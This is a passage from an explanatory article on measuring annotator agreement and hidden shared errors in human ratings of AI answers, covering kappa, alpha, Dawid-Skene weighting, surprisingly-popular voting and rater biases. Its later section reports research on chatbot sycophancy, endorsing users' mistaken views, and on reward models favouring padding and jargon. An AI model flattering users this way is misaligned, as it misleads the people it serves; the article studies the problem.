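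These figures imply that the two annotators marked only one article in common. The low kappa therefore reflects a real problem, because they rarely agreed on where the effect occurred. But a single article can also change kappa a lot. If each had marked as many articles as they did, but with two in common instead of one, kappa would have been 0.54.

Researchers call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, and some avoid it by using a different coefficient. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic advice that language models give in India, uses PABAK, which depends only on observed agreement and the number of categories. With two categories, PABAK is twice the observed agreement minus 1, so it is 0.8 for the *BAIT* annotators. But *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) warns that PABAK's lowest possible value can be high. If one annotator marks three articles out of 50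 and another marks four, they can disagree on at most seven, so their PABAK would be 0.72 even if they never marked the same article. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) more cautiously reports raw agreement beside the corrected coefficients.

Ratings of AI answers are often skewed because most of the answers are good. For *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), three trained annotators rated each of 5,364 answers on several qualities. Alpha averaged only 0.28, although all three annotators agreed 81% of the time. On a sample of 210 answers, their ratings matched those of a more expert team 91% of the time on average, which suggests that many of the labels were sound despite the low alpha. The 91% match is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because someone who gave every answer the most common score might also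 have matched the experts often, and the two teams may have shared misconceptions.

### Why correlation is not agreement

Some researchers report the Pearson correlation between annotators' scores, which measures how closely the scores rise and fall together. It doesn't change if one annotator is consistently stricter or uses a narrower range. If one annotator scores three items 1, 2 and 3 and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect, even though they never give an item the same score.

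In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) found this problem in their own benchmark. Three fluent Bangla speakers had rated, from 1 to 5, how well emojis chosen by eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. The correlations between pairs of annotators were 0.17, 0.18 and 0.17, which the researchers at first described as "low but positive agreement". But the annotators' average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, and alpha was 0.014, barely above chance. One pair had a correlation of 0.166 but an alpha of −0.109, slightly worse than chance.

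Every annotator rated all eight models, so a constant difference in strictness would cancel out when comparing models. But these annotators also disagreed about which models were better, and removing one of the three changed the winner in two cases out of three. The panel's average ranking mostly followed the number of emojis, which explained 78.7% of the variation between models. The annotators did not all share this preference, and they also differed on length. One strongly favoured longer outputs, another favoured them slightly, and the third showed no clear preference.

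### What nine raters add

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much averaging improves reliability. If one rater's scores have reliability r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, asked people to rate two chatbot answers to each of 100 prompts. Some participants read the answers and others heard them. For the written answers, a single rater's reliability, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.241. The formula then gives:

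| Raters | 1 | 3 | 9 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the average | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

The study itself reports 0.738 for an average of 8.9 raters. The formula also explains why the drawings in the first section had a correlation of .39 between two people's ratings but a reliability of .84 for the average of eight.

A reliability of 0.74 means only that a second panel of nine from the same pool should produce fairly similar averages. The two panels might match because both recognise good answers or because both like long ones. The formula has the same denominator as the effective number of votes in the previous section, but it uses the correlation between annotators' ratings, where a high value counts as good, instead of the correlation between their errors, where a high value was bad. Without correct answers, nobody can tell how much of the correlation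 between ratings comes from quality and how much from a shared error.

Suppose half of the variation the raters share reflects quality and the other half reflects an unrelated preference for length. The average of nine raters would then correlate at 0.61 with quality. With more raters, the reliability of the average would approach 1, but its correlation with quality would never exceed 0.71.

Broukhim and colleagues' raters gave longer answers higher scores. The effect was about 40% larger for people who read the answers than for people who heard the same words, so better content can explain at most part of it. The average ratings for spoken answers had a reliability of 0.81, slightly higher than for text. Yet the two panels preferred the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, although they agreed more often when the preferences were strong. If every prompt had one objectively better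 answer, at least one panel would have been wrong on the other 47. But both panels may be right if the ratings record taste, because people may want different things from an answer they read and one they hear.

### Removing the annotators who disagree

Developers also use agreement to decide whose work to keep. Imagine that four annotators label 100 pairs of chatbot answers. They are right on 80 pairs, but on the other 20 they all fall for a long, wrong answer. Three more people join them. One checks every answer and is always right. Another always picks the longer answer, which is correct on 60 of the 80 pairs that the first four got right. The third picks at random.

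| Annotator | Agreement with each of the four | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| One of the original four | 100% | 80% |
| Checks every answer | 80% | 100% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 80% | 60% |
| Clicks at random | About 50% | About 50% |

Removing annotators with less than 70% agreement excludes the one who clicks at random and does no harm. Raising the cut-off to 90% leaves only the four who share the blind spot. No cut-off separates the annotator who checks everything from the one who just picks the longer answer.

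Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested such filters on two datasets where other checks had already identified spammers, or careless workers. One contained 123 people's ratings of potentially harmful language, and the other was a survey of 207 crowdworkers. In the first dataset, a filter based on kappa identified spammers most accurately when it removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of annotators. In the survey, no filter was more accurate than removing nobody. Removing more than about 5% of annotators moved the average labels away from those of the genuine participants.

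The filters worked well on simulated spammers who clicked at random. But most real spammers were hard to distinguish from genuine annotators, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always gives the most common answer can agree with the others quite often. Both datasets recorded opinions, so the annotators the filters wrongly removed held minority views and had not necessarily spotted an error.

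On factual tasks, a dissenter may well have noticed something the others missed. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, annotators checked whether texts were factually consistent with their sources. When they revised their labels, 69.3% of the changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one annotator had found an error that the other had missed. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who were sceptical of AI detected errors in AI suggestions better than people who favoured automation. If most of a panel trusted the suggestions, a filter based on agreement could remove the sceptics.

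Filtering annotators also makes the final agreement figure harder to interpret. The annotators of *DpgMedia2019* (2019), a dataset on partisanship in Dutch news, initially had an alpha of 0.142. The researchers scored annotators by how often they wrote meaningful comments, which is a reasonable way to find careless work, but they chose the cut-off by looking at the alpha that would result. A higher alpha was therefore partly a product of the filter, and was not independent evidence that the filter worked.

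### Test questions and clearer guidelines

Test questions with known answers are safer than removing dissenters, because they catch inattention without penalising unusual opinions. Broukhim and colleagues showed participants one coherent answer and one nonsensical answer, and excluded the 12 of 106 who preferred the nonsensical one.

Schroeder and colleagues took their test questions from a trial round. For one dataset, they chose four questions on which 13 or 14 of 15 annotators had agreed. This was a sensible way to check basic understanding of a subjective task, but on factual items the same method can record a shared error as the correct answer.

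How often that happens depends on how misleading the items are. Suppose a developer applies the same rule, at least 13 matching answers out of 15, to the previous section's dataset of 80% easy and 20% misleading items. Annotators choose the wrong answer to a misleading item 60% of the time, so they rarely reach such a large majority for it, and fewer than one test question in 100 would have a wrong answer. If they chose the wrong answer 90% of the time, one test question in five would have a wrong answer, and an annotator who answered it correctly would be marked wrong.

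Rewriting the guidelines can reduce disagreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) independently classified texts from published political-science studies. On one task, they replaced brief instructions with clearer definitions, rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. When they classified the same texts again, alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the texts twice, but vague instructions plausibly caused much of the original disagreement.

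The same researchers warn that a rule can raise agreement while making the labels less valid. For example, coders will agree more if they must mark every unclear text as "no", even when many of those texts deserve a "yes". Counting a keyword is even easier to repeat, but it may miss the concept a study is meant to measure. Similarly, the style guide imagined in the first section, which favoured detailed answers, would probably have made the Mercury and Venus panel unanimous.

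### Training only on comparisons that people agree on

If agreement identified the most useful labels, a model trained on high-agreement labels should perform better. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues tested this at Apple with a simulated walking figure in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024). A program called a policy controlled the figure and had to learn to make it stand, walk or run. The policy first explored different movements without a goal. The researchers then selected 200 pairs of video clips, and for each pair, 50 people judged which clip was the better example of the task. They could also call a tie or answer "cannot tell".

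The majority determined the label. After discarding 27 pairs for which most people couldn't tell, the researchers trained reward models on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random. They trained a policy with each reward model and compared its performance with that of a policy trained on the simulator's own scoring rule. A score of 1 means the two policies did equally well.

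| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst results on every task, so agreement carried some information. But the pairs with the highest agreement did worse than randomly chosen pairs for standing and walking, and their small lead for running was within one standard deviation. One possible reason is that people agree most on obvious comparisons, while a reward model also needs to learn from close ones. Only 173 pairs were usable, so the highest and lowest groups shared 27 of them, and the experiment may understate the difference between the groups.

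Agreement also rose over the ten rounds of feedback in the main training runs, with Fleiss' kappa going from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. After the first round, policies trained on human labels were ahead of policies trained on labels calculated from the simulator's scoring rule. After the last round they were behind, scoring 0.61 against 0.96 for standing and 0.80 against 0.91 for walking. The clips changed from round to round, so this doesn't show that agreement did harm. Metcalf and colleagues think people found it harder to guide the figure once its movements were close to the goal. In one example, a figure trained to walk was running, with both feet off the ground.

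### What low agreement can show

Disagreement sets a minimum error rate on questions that have one right answer. If two annotators give different answers, at least one is wrong, so a pair who differ on 10% of items must have an average error rate of at least 5%. Their agreement on the other 90% doesn't limit how high the error rate could be, because both could be wrong on those items.

The pattern of disagreement can also indicate its cause. One *BAIT* annotator found "negativity bias" in 24 articles and the other in 11, which suggests that they had different thresholds. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with unstated parts, alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches with the same guidelines, mainly because different people had labelled them. Nakamura and colleagues found that crowdworkers and language models also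 tended to disagree on the texts that had divided the research team. This suggests that the texts or instructions were ambiguous and that one coder's carelessness was not the main cause.

Developers can therefore use disagreement to choose items for review, but this works best for errors that only a modest majority of annotators make. In the 80/20 dataset, five annotators are unanimous on 59% of the easy items and 9% of the misleading ones. An expert who correctly relabelled every item without a unanimous vote would review 51% of the dataset and reduce the share of wrong labels from 14.3% to 1.6%. If annotators chose the wrong answer to misleading items 90% of the time, they would be unanimous on 59% of those items too. The same review would then reduce the share of wrong labels only from 20.5% to 11.8%.

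## Can weighting annotators by reliability expose an error they share?

A developer can keep all the annotators, rather than removing those who often disagree with the panel, and give more weight to those who seem more accurate. This works well against careless annotators, even when nobody knows the correct answers, but not against a shared error, because the annotators who make it agree with one another and so look reliable. Weighting can then make a wrong label look more certain than a majority vote would.

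### How the Dawid-Skene method works

The standard weighting method comes from medicine, where several doctors may record different things about the same patient. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the patient's true condition. For labels, the method has four steps:

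1. Guess the correct label of every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and draw up an error table for each annotator. With two labels, A and B, the table shows how often the annotator answered A and how often B on the A items, and the same for the B items.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each label for each item, so that votes from annotators with few errors count for more.
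4. Draw up new tables from these probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that an item's correct label is c is proportional to

share of items with label c × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability, taken from annotator 1's table, that they would give the vote they gave on this item if the correct label were c. The other annotators' probabilities are defined the same way. Multiplying these probabilities is valid only if the annotators' errors are independent once the correct label is known.

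If an annotator is equally accurate on A items and B items, the weight of their vote is the natural logarithm of accuracy / (1 − accuracy). An accuracy of 80% gives a weight of 1.39, and 98% gives 3.89. Someone who is right half the time has a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their votes count as evidence for the opposite answer. The method needs at least three annotators. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* explains, in a study of three radiologists, that two annotators don't provide enough information to estimate their error rates.

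Weighting often improves labels when some annotators are careless. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2023) used a dataset in which crowdworkers judged whether one text follows from another. Some workers answered many questions but were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. With five labels per item, a majority vote was right 84.5% of the time and Dawid-Skene weighting 89.9%. With only two labels per item, Dawid-Skene did slightly worse than the majority vote, at 75.7% against 76.9%.

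### Five annotators, one of whom checks

Suppose five annotators compare 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers and mark either the left or the right answer as better. As in the previous section's example, four of them choose a long, wrong answer on 20% of the pairs (200), while the fifth checks everything and is always right. The long answer appears on each side equally often, and each of the four also clicks the wrong button on a random 2% of pairs.

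The method starts from the majority vote, which differs from the answer the four meant to give on only about one pair in 2,000. It then compares each annotator's votes with the majority's, so the four seem to make almost no mistakes, while the checker seems to be wrong on every misleading pair.

| | Actual accuracy | Dawid-Skene estimate | Weight of one vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four | 79% | 98% | 3.89 |
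| The checker | 100% | 80% | 1.39 |

Further rounds barely change these figures. If the answer the four share were correct, all remaining errors would be independent, as the method assumes. The model therefore fits the votes perfectly, and a statistical test of its fit would reveal no problem.

On a typical misleading pair, the four choose the long answer and the checker chooses the other. The weights add up to 4 × 3.89 − 1.39, or about 14.2, in favour of the wrong answer, which is odds of about 1.4 million to one. If we treated all five as independent and 80% accurate, the same 4–1 vote would give odds of only 64 to one. When one of the four accidentally clicks on the correct answer, making the vote 3–2, Dawid-Skene still gives odds of 600 to one in favour of the wrong answer.

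In this example, the weighting never changes which answer wins, only the confidence in it, and that change makes the errors harder to find. A developer who sent every split vote to an expert would catch practically all the misleading pairs, but one who sent only the labels with an estimated probability below 99% would catch almost none.

Torrance (1994) found the same pattern when such methods are used to evaluate diagnostic tests. The methods underestimate the error rates of observers whose errors depend on one another and overestimate those of independent observers in the same group.

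Knowing the annotators' true accuracy would not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose test questions had shown that the four are right 79% of the time and the checker 99%. A calculation that assumes independent errors would still favor four matching votes over the checker's, by about two to one, because it would count one shared mistake as four separate pieces of evidence.

### Why votes alone cannot settle it

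The same votes could also arise if the four were right about those 200 pairs and the fifth annotator were wrong, perhaps because the fifth distrusts long answers and rejects them even when they are correct. Any method that uses only the votes must return the same labels in both cases, although the correct labels differ on 200 pairs. A larger dataset doesn't help, because its votes would also be the same in both cases.

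*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) studies annotators who deliberately agree on wrong answers, but people with a shared blind spot can produce the same votes without planning to. Its method uses patterns of agreement to split annotators into two groups, but it needs outside information to decide which group to trust. A developer must either know at least one trustworthy annotator or assume that most are honest. In the example, assuming an honest majority would favour the four. Naming the checker as trustworthy would point to the right answers, but the method's theory requires at least five honest annotators when there are two possible labels.

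Their simulations also show that weighting can be less accurate than counting votes equally. In the simulations, 60 annotators labelled 5,000 items, and colluders all gave the same wrong answer on half the items and the correct answer on the rest. As the share of colluders rose, Dawid-Skene's accuracy quickly fell to about 50%. The majority vote declined more slowly and remained more accurate until colluders made up half the panel. When the researchers identified one honest annotator in advance, their own method beat the others at most levels of collusion.

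### Models that allow dependence

Many later models drop or loosen some of Dawid and Skene's assumptions. One widely used model, GLAD, allows items to differ in difficulty. As Ueda and colleagues describe it, the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−ability × ease))

where ease is always positive. An annotator with positive ability therefore has a better than even chance on every item, however hard it is. GLAD can represent a blurry photograph on which competent people are reduced to guessing. It cannot represent a misleading item on which people who are usually right tend to be wrong, which is what a shared blind spot produces.

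Other models group similar annotators or estimate how their answers are correlated. Ueda and colleagues report that one of these, Enhanced BCC, performs better on many datasets. Such a model could give four matching votes less weight than four independent ones. But even if it counted the four as one vote, each answer would have one vote, and there would be no basis for choosing the checker's.

Information about the annotators can help expose a bias that belongs to a particular group. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) reports that native English speakers marked 16.9% of a set of comments as toxic, compared with 11.8% for non-native speakers. Its model, GroupAnno, estimates how age, gender, education and language affect annotators' error rates. The model needs those details about each annotator, starts from the majority vote, and still assumes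 that annotators' answers to an item are independent given the correct label and their individual error rates. A difference between groups doesn't show which group is right, and if every group shares an error, there may be no difference to detect.

Extra ratings can help with some biases. When people rate several qualities of a text at once, a strong impression of one can affect their ratings of the others, which psychologists call the halo effect. In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, Ito and Kashima (2024) had crowdworkers rate restaurant reviews and personal profiles on five criteria, such as readability and coherence. Some tasks asked for one criterion and others for all five. They used the separate ratings as their less biased standard, and models that allowed for the halo effect predicted those ratings better than a simpler model did. This approach needs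 ratings on several criteria and some assurance that the separate ratings are sound. Ito and Kashima acknowledge that an overall impression can influence the separate ratings too.

A developer who suspects a particular bias can also make an assumption about what the labels should look like. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, studied labels that favour one group of items over another, for example because of the gender of the people described. If every annotator leans the same way, the bias of the majority vote can grow roughly with the square root of the number of annotators until it reaches its maximum. Their algorithm, FairCrowd, adjusts the labels until positive ones are about equally common in both groups. It needs no correct labels, but the developer must name the feature and decide that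 the rates should be similar. Applying the same rule to answer length would limit a preference for long answers, but it would do harm if long answers really were better more often.

Models with hidden common factors are meant to separate an item's quality from other influences on the judges. *JABER* cites one such method, CARE, which was designed for panels of AI judges. In the five-annotator example, however, the answer the four share could be the truth or the effect of a hidden bias, and telling which would require an extra assumption or some trusted labels.

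### Reviewing a label or making a new one

*JABER*, published in November 2026, is about a developer who must decide whether to trust an existing label. The developer can accept the label, ask a reviewer whether it is right, request a new label, pay for a more reliable final decision, or leave the item unresolved. After each review or new label, the method updates the probability of every combination of two facts: whether the label is correct, and whether a shared bias is influencing the judgements.

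In the paper's model, the log-odds that a reviewer approves a label are +w if the label is correct and −w if it is wrong. A shared bias in favour of the label adds d to these log-odds. Suppose w is 1.39, so that unbiased reviewers approve 80% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones. If d is twice w, biased reviewers approve 80% of wrong labels.

Suppose a label starts with an 80% chance of being correct, and eight of ten reviewers approve it. If we treat the reviews as independent, each approval multiplies the odds that the label is correct by four and each rejection divides them by four, so the odds rise from 4:1 to 16,384:1. But a wrong label favoured by a shared bias would typically receive the same eight approvals. *JABER* proves that whenever d is larger than w, the calculated probability that such a label is correct approaches 100% as the number of reviews grows without limit.

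Allowing for the bias in the calculation prevents false certainty. Suppose there was initially a 30% chance that the bias was active. When d is exactly twice w, you can't use reviews to distinguish a correct label without bias from a wrong label with it, so the ratio between the probabilities of those two cases never changes. The probability that the label is correct settles at 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or about 90%, however many more reviews the developer buys.

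In recorded judgements by AI models on deliberately misleading items from a benchmark called LLMBar, later judgements supported 68.8% of correct initial choices and 68.5% of incorrect ones. A further approval therefore gave almost no evidence of whether the choice was right.

A new label can provide information that another review can't. The paper proves that when reviews are useless in this way, a new label is still informative on average if the ratio of bias to skill is different for new annotators than for reviewers. This might happen if reviewers tend to defer to the existing label while new annotators look up the answer. If the ratio is the same, new labels are as uninformative as reviews.

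Most of the evidence that the method saves money comes from simulations that follow the paper's own model, with all its settings known. The total cost included checks and wrong or unresolved labels. Across 25 simulated combinations of bias, *JABER* lowered this cost by an average of 4.65% compared with a version that tracked correctness and bias separately. In another simulation, planning several checks ahead instead of one saved 10.05% when errors were expensive and 3.40% when they were cheaper. Lower cost didn't always mean fewer errors. Compared with the separate-tracking version, the method accepted more wrong labels in five of six settings with cheap errors, but fewer in all six with expensive errors.

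The researchers also ran the method with real AI models on 40 factual claims, but they created the shared error themselves by giving the models a background text that could be misleading. *JABER* made no errors, and a method that treated judgements as independent made one. With only 40 claims, that difference could easily be chance. The separate-tracking version also made no errors, and *JABER* cost only 2.67% less. A sequence of checks fixed in advance did exactly as well as *JABER*.

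One of the claims was that *The Hobbit* was not published on 21 September 1937. It was, so the initial label, "refuted", was correct. But the background text gave the date as 22 September, and both a review and a new label supported the false claim. The method switched to the wrong label and gave it a 75.6% chance of being correct, which was too low to accept given how serious an error would be. It therefore left the final decision to a model that looked up the evidence without seeing the misleading text, and that model restored the correct label.

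Users must also estimate how reliable each kind of check is and how strongly a bias affects it. For the 40 claims, the researchers based these estimates on 16 other claims with known answers. In a test on health questions, they estimated that new labels were 72.7% accurate, when the actual figure was 80%. As a result, *JABER* left every item unresolved, even where replacing the labels would have cost less.

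### Asking what other people will answer

Asking each person to predict how others will answer also provides information that votes don't contain. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that receives more votes than people predicted on average.

They illustrate the rule with two yes-or-no questions, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. Philadelphia is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Columbia really is the capital of its state. In their model of ideally rational respondents, the votes and the respondents' confidence are the same for both questions:

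| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters and no voters | 67% and 83% | 67% and 83% |
| Yes votes that yes voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes that no voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The majority is wrong about Philadelphia and right about Columbia, but the first two rows don't show the difference. Prelec and colleagues prove that, in general, votes and confidence are not enough to identify the correct answer, even with unlimited ideal respondents. The predictions make it possible because they reflect how people would expect the vote to go if the other answer were true. If Philadelphia were the capital, almost everyone would vote yes. Nobody is certain which answer is true, so people predict a yes vote between that near-unanimous result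 and the actual 67%, and the actual vote is therefore lower than predicted.

In tests on 490 real items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It did best on questions about state capitals, with 48% fewer errors. It also helped correct art professionals' shared tendency to assume that an unfamiliar work is cheap. When a work was worth $100,000, an average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule corrected this by accepting the higher price range when only about 25% of the panel voted for it.

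*Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior* (2021) describes a related method for open-ended questions, which also uses people's predictions of one another's answers. On one question, the method found the correct answer even though only three respondents had given it. When people rank several answers, collecting a full set of predictions quickly becomes impractical, because even four answers can be ranked in 24 ways. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) therefore develops a version that uses partial votes and predictions.

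The rule is less useful when people have little idea what others think. If everyone predicts an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is the same as the majority's, as the economist Aurélien Baillon points out in MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*. When Prelec and colleagues put trivia questions to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, predictions fell between 40% and 60% for 81% of the questions, compared with 22% in the other studies. The rule reduced errors by only 14%.

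The rule can also fail if informed people don't realise they are in the minority. Suppose 80% of annotators choose the Venus essay and predict that 90% of the panel will do the same. The other 20% look up the answer, assume most people will check too, and predict that only 20% will choose the essay. The average prediction is 76%, which is below the essay's actual 80%, so the rule selects the wrong answer. If the annotators who checked had predicted 85%, the average would have been 89% and the rule would have selected the right one.

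Finally, someone on the panel has to choose the correct answer, because an answer with no votes can't be more popular than predicted. This is a serious limitation for small panels. Even if a fifth of the available annotators would check the Mercury item, 33% of randomly chosen panels of five would include none of them. A larger panel would probably include some, but if everyone in the pool believes that Venus is, on average, the closest planet to Earth, neither their votes nor their predictions can lead to Mercury.

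## Which errors do people who rate AI answers have in common?

Researchers can't detect an error that most raters share from the votes alone, so they need something to compare the votes with. Some check the answers carefully themselves, and others change one feature of an answer, such as its tone, to see whether the verdicts change. They have found several tendencies this way, but not all of them are widely shared. If raters choose a list over a paragraph 55% of the time, everyone may lean slightly towards lists, or one rater in ten may always choose the list while the rest have no preference. In the second case, a developer could fix the problem by replacing the few raters who always choose lists.

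### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave chatbots hidden instructions about tone. Some answers had to sound authoritative and others cautious, and some had to use technical language and others short, simple words. The chatbots summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. Crowdworkers then looked for errors in 1,500 answers. About four people judged each answer, and the most common verdict became the label. The researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups found factual errors at very different rates:

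| Style of answer | Errors according to crowdworkers | Errors according to the researchers | Share of errors missed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 80% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 76% |

The last column is based on the assumptions that the researchers' sample was typical and that every error the crowdworkers marked was real. If some of those marked errors were false alarms, the crowdworkers missed even more real ones. The labels came from a vote, so when an error was missed, most of the people who judged the answer had usually overlooked it. A larger panel from the same pool would probably have overlooked it too.

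The sample contained only about 60 answers in each style, so the researchers' error rates are based on roughly 6 to 15 faulty answers per style. They also acknowledge that their checks weren't strictly unbiased. The small difference between the error rates they found for assertive and ordinary answers could easily be due to chance, but the crowdworkers found far fewer errors than the researchers did in almost every style.

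Complex wording seemed to hide repetition from the crowdworkers, who found it in only 3.2% of complex answers, while the researchers found it in 15.2%. It did not hide factual errors in the same way, since the two groups differed less on them in complex answers than in simple ones.

The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence per pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time, they had to read both answers and look for seven kinds of error.

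Raters may also care less about factual errors than about other faults. In a separate experiment on 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues had one group mark errors and another score each answer overall from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The experiment can't fully show whether raters didn't care about factual errors or didn't notice them, because the people who marked the errors were also crowdworkers. If they missed most factual errors, the analysis would underestimate how much those errors matter to people who notice them.

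First impressions also seem to influence the error marks. People were more likely to mark an answer as factually wrong when the researchers paired it with the wrong question, although the instructions asked them to judge facts separately from relevance. This resembles the halo effect in the restaurant reviews from the previous section. It makes a confident, well-organised answer even harder to judge, because those qualities can also raise its accuracy score.

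### Agreement with the user

Chatbots often endorse a user's views even when those views are wrong, a tendency known as sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether raters encourage it. The researchers took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people preferred an answer, with the others held constant.

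No single feature made more than about a 6-percentage-point difference to the chance that raters preferred an answer. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more popular. The result is an average across the data and doesn't show how many raters favored agreement.

A second experiment used 266 misconceptions, such as "brown sugar is healthier than white sugar", and imagined a user stating each one. For each one, five crowdworkers compared an answer that corrected the user with one that argued for the misconception, which gave 1,330 judgements. The researchers counted both the choices of the average rater and the majority verdict of the five. People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

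Both counts are useful because the average doesn't show whether people fall for the same misconceptions. A majority vote usually corrects an error when the misconception behind it fools only a minority of raters, but makes the error more likely when it fools most of them, as with the misleading items in the second section. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's preferences as a possible remedy, but that would help only with misconceptions that most raters see through.

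The researchers deliberately made the experiment difficult by generating 4,096 false answers to each misconception, using a reward model to pick the best one, and telling raters not to check facts elsewhere. The raters also weren't the users who held the mistaken belief, so those who chose the false answer weren't responding to agreement with their own view and had probably found it convincing. The result is better evidence that persuasive falsehoods mislead people than that raters like flattery.

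Agreeing with a user is often right, which complicates the analysis of existing data. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), therefore separated valid user claims from invalid ones. The researchers used an AI model to grade how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claim. The model's labels for inappropriate agreement matched the human majority's on 92% of 299 test examples. The researchers then compared preferred and rejected answers in three collections: HH-RLHF, the public voting site Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, the five-country collection described in the first section.

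| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer agrees more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agree equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer agrees less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference between "more" and "less", in points | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Same difference, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Same difference, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

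Much of the preference for agreement is for agreement with valid claims. The three collections differ sharply on invalid claims about morals or relationships. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement with these, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it. Raters therefore don't all share a preference for unjustified agreement.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that how each project collected its data may explain part of the difference. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so an answer that agrees with the user agrees with the voter. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had to choose as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment was designed to study diverse values. But the questions also differed, and Chatbot Arena usually compares answers from two different models. If the better model is also more agreeable, its wins will look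 like a preference for agreement.

### Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

Long answers often contain more information than short ones, so a preference for them isn't necessarily a bias. Hosking and colleagues found that people gave longer answers higher scores until repetition became a problem. To find out whether people like length for its own sake, researchers have to add words without adding information.

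Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for five features. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add a feature, such as jargon, and then rewrite the result to remove it. Both versions had therefore been rewritten, which makes it less likely that people were reacting to side effects of the rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers judged four features, and the researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions required specialist knowledge.

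The table compares their verdicts with those of four reward models. It leaves out pairs that ended in a tie or a three-way split.

| Feature added | Human majority preferred it | Reward models preferred it | Pairs with a unanimous human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| List format | About 90% | About 90% | 42% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | 16% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | 32% |
| Agreement with the user | About 50% | Similar | 22% |
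| Vagueness | Much less often than the models | About 61% | 57% |

The majority of human raters usually rejected padding and jargon. Reward models gave padded answers the higher score nearly twice as often as people preferred them, and did the same for jargon more than twice as often, so a reward model's biases are not always copies of its raters' biases.

People and models shared only one strong preference, which was for lists. The majority vote made this preference look stronger than it was. The figures imply that individual raters chose the list in at most 77% of their votes, but the majority chose it for about 90% of the pairs. A list may be easier to read, so preferring it is reasonable if the label should record readability, but it would be a mistake to treat the list as more accurate.

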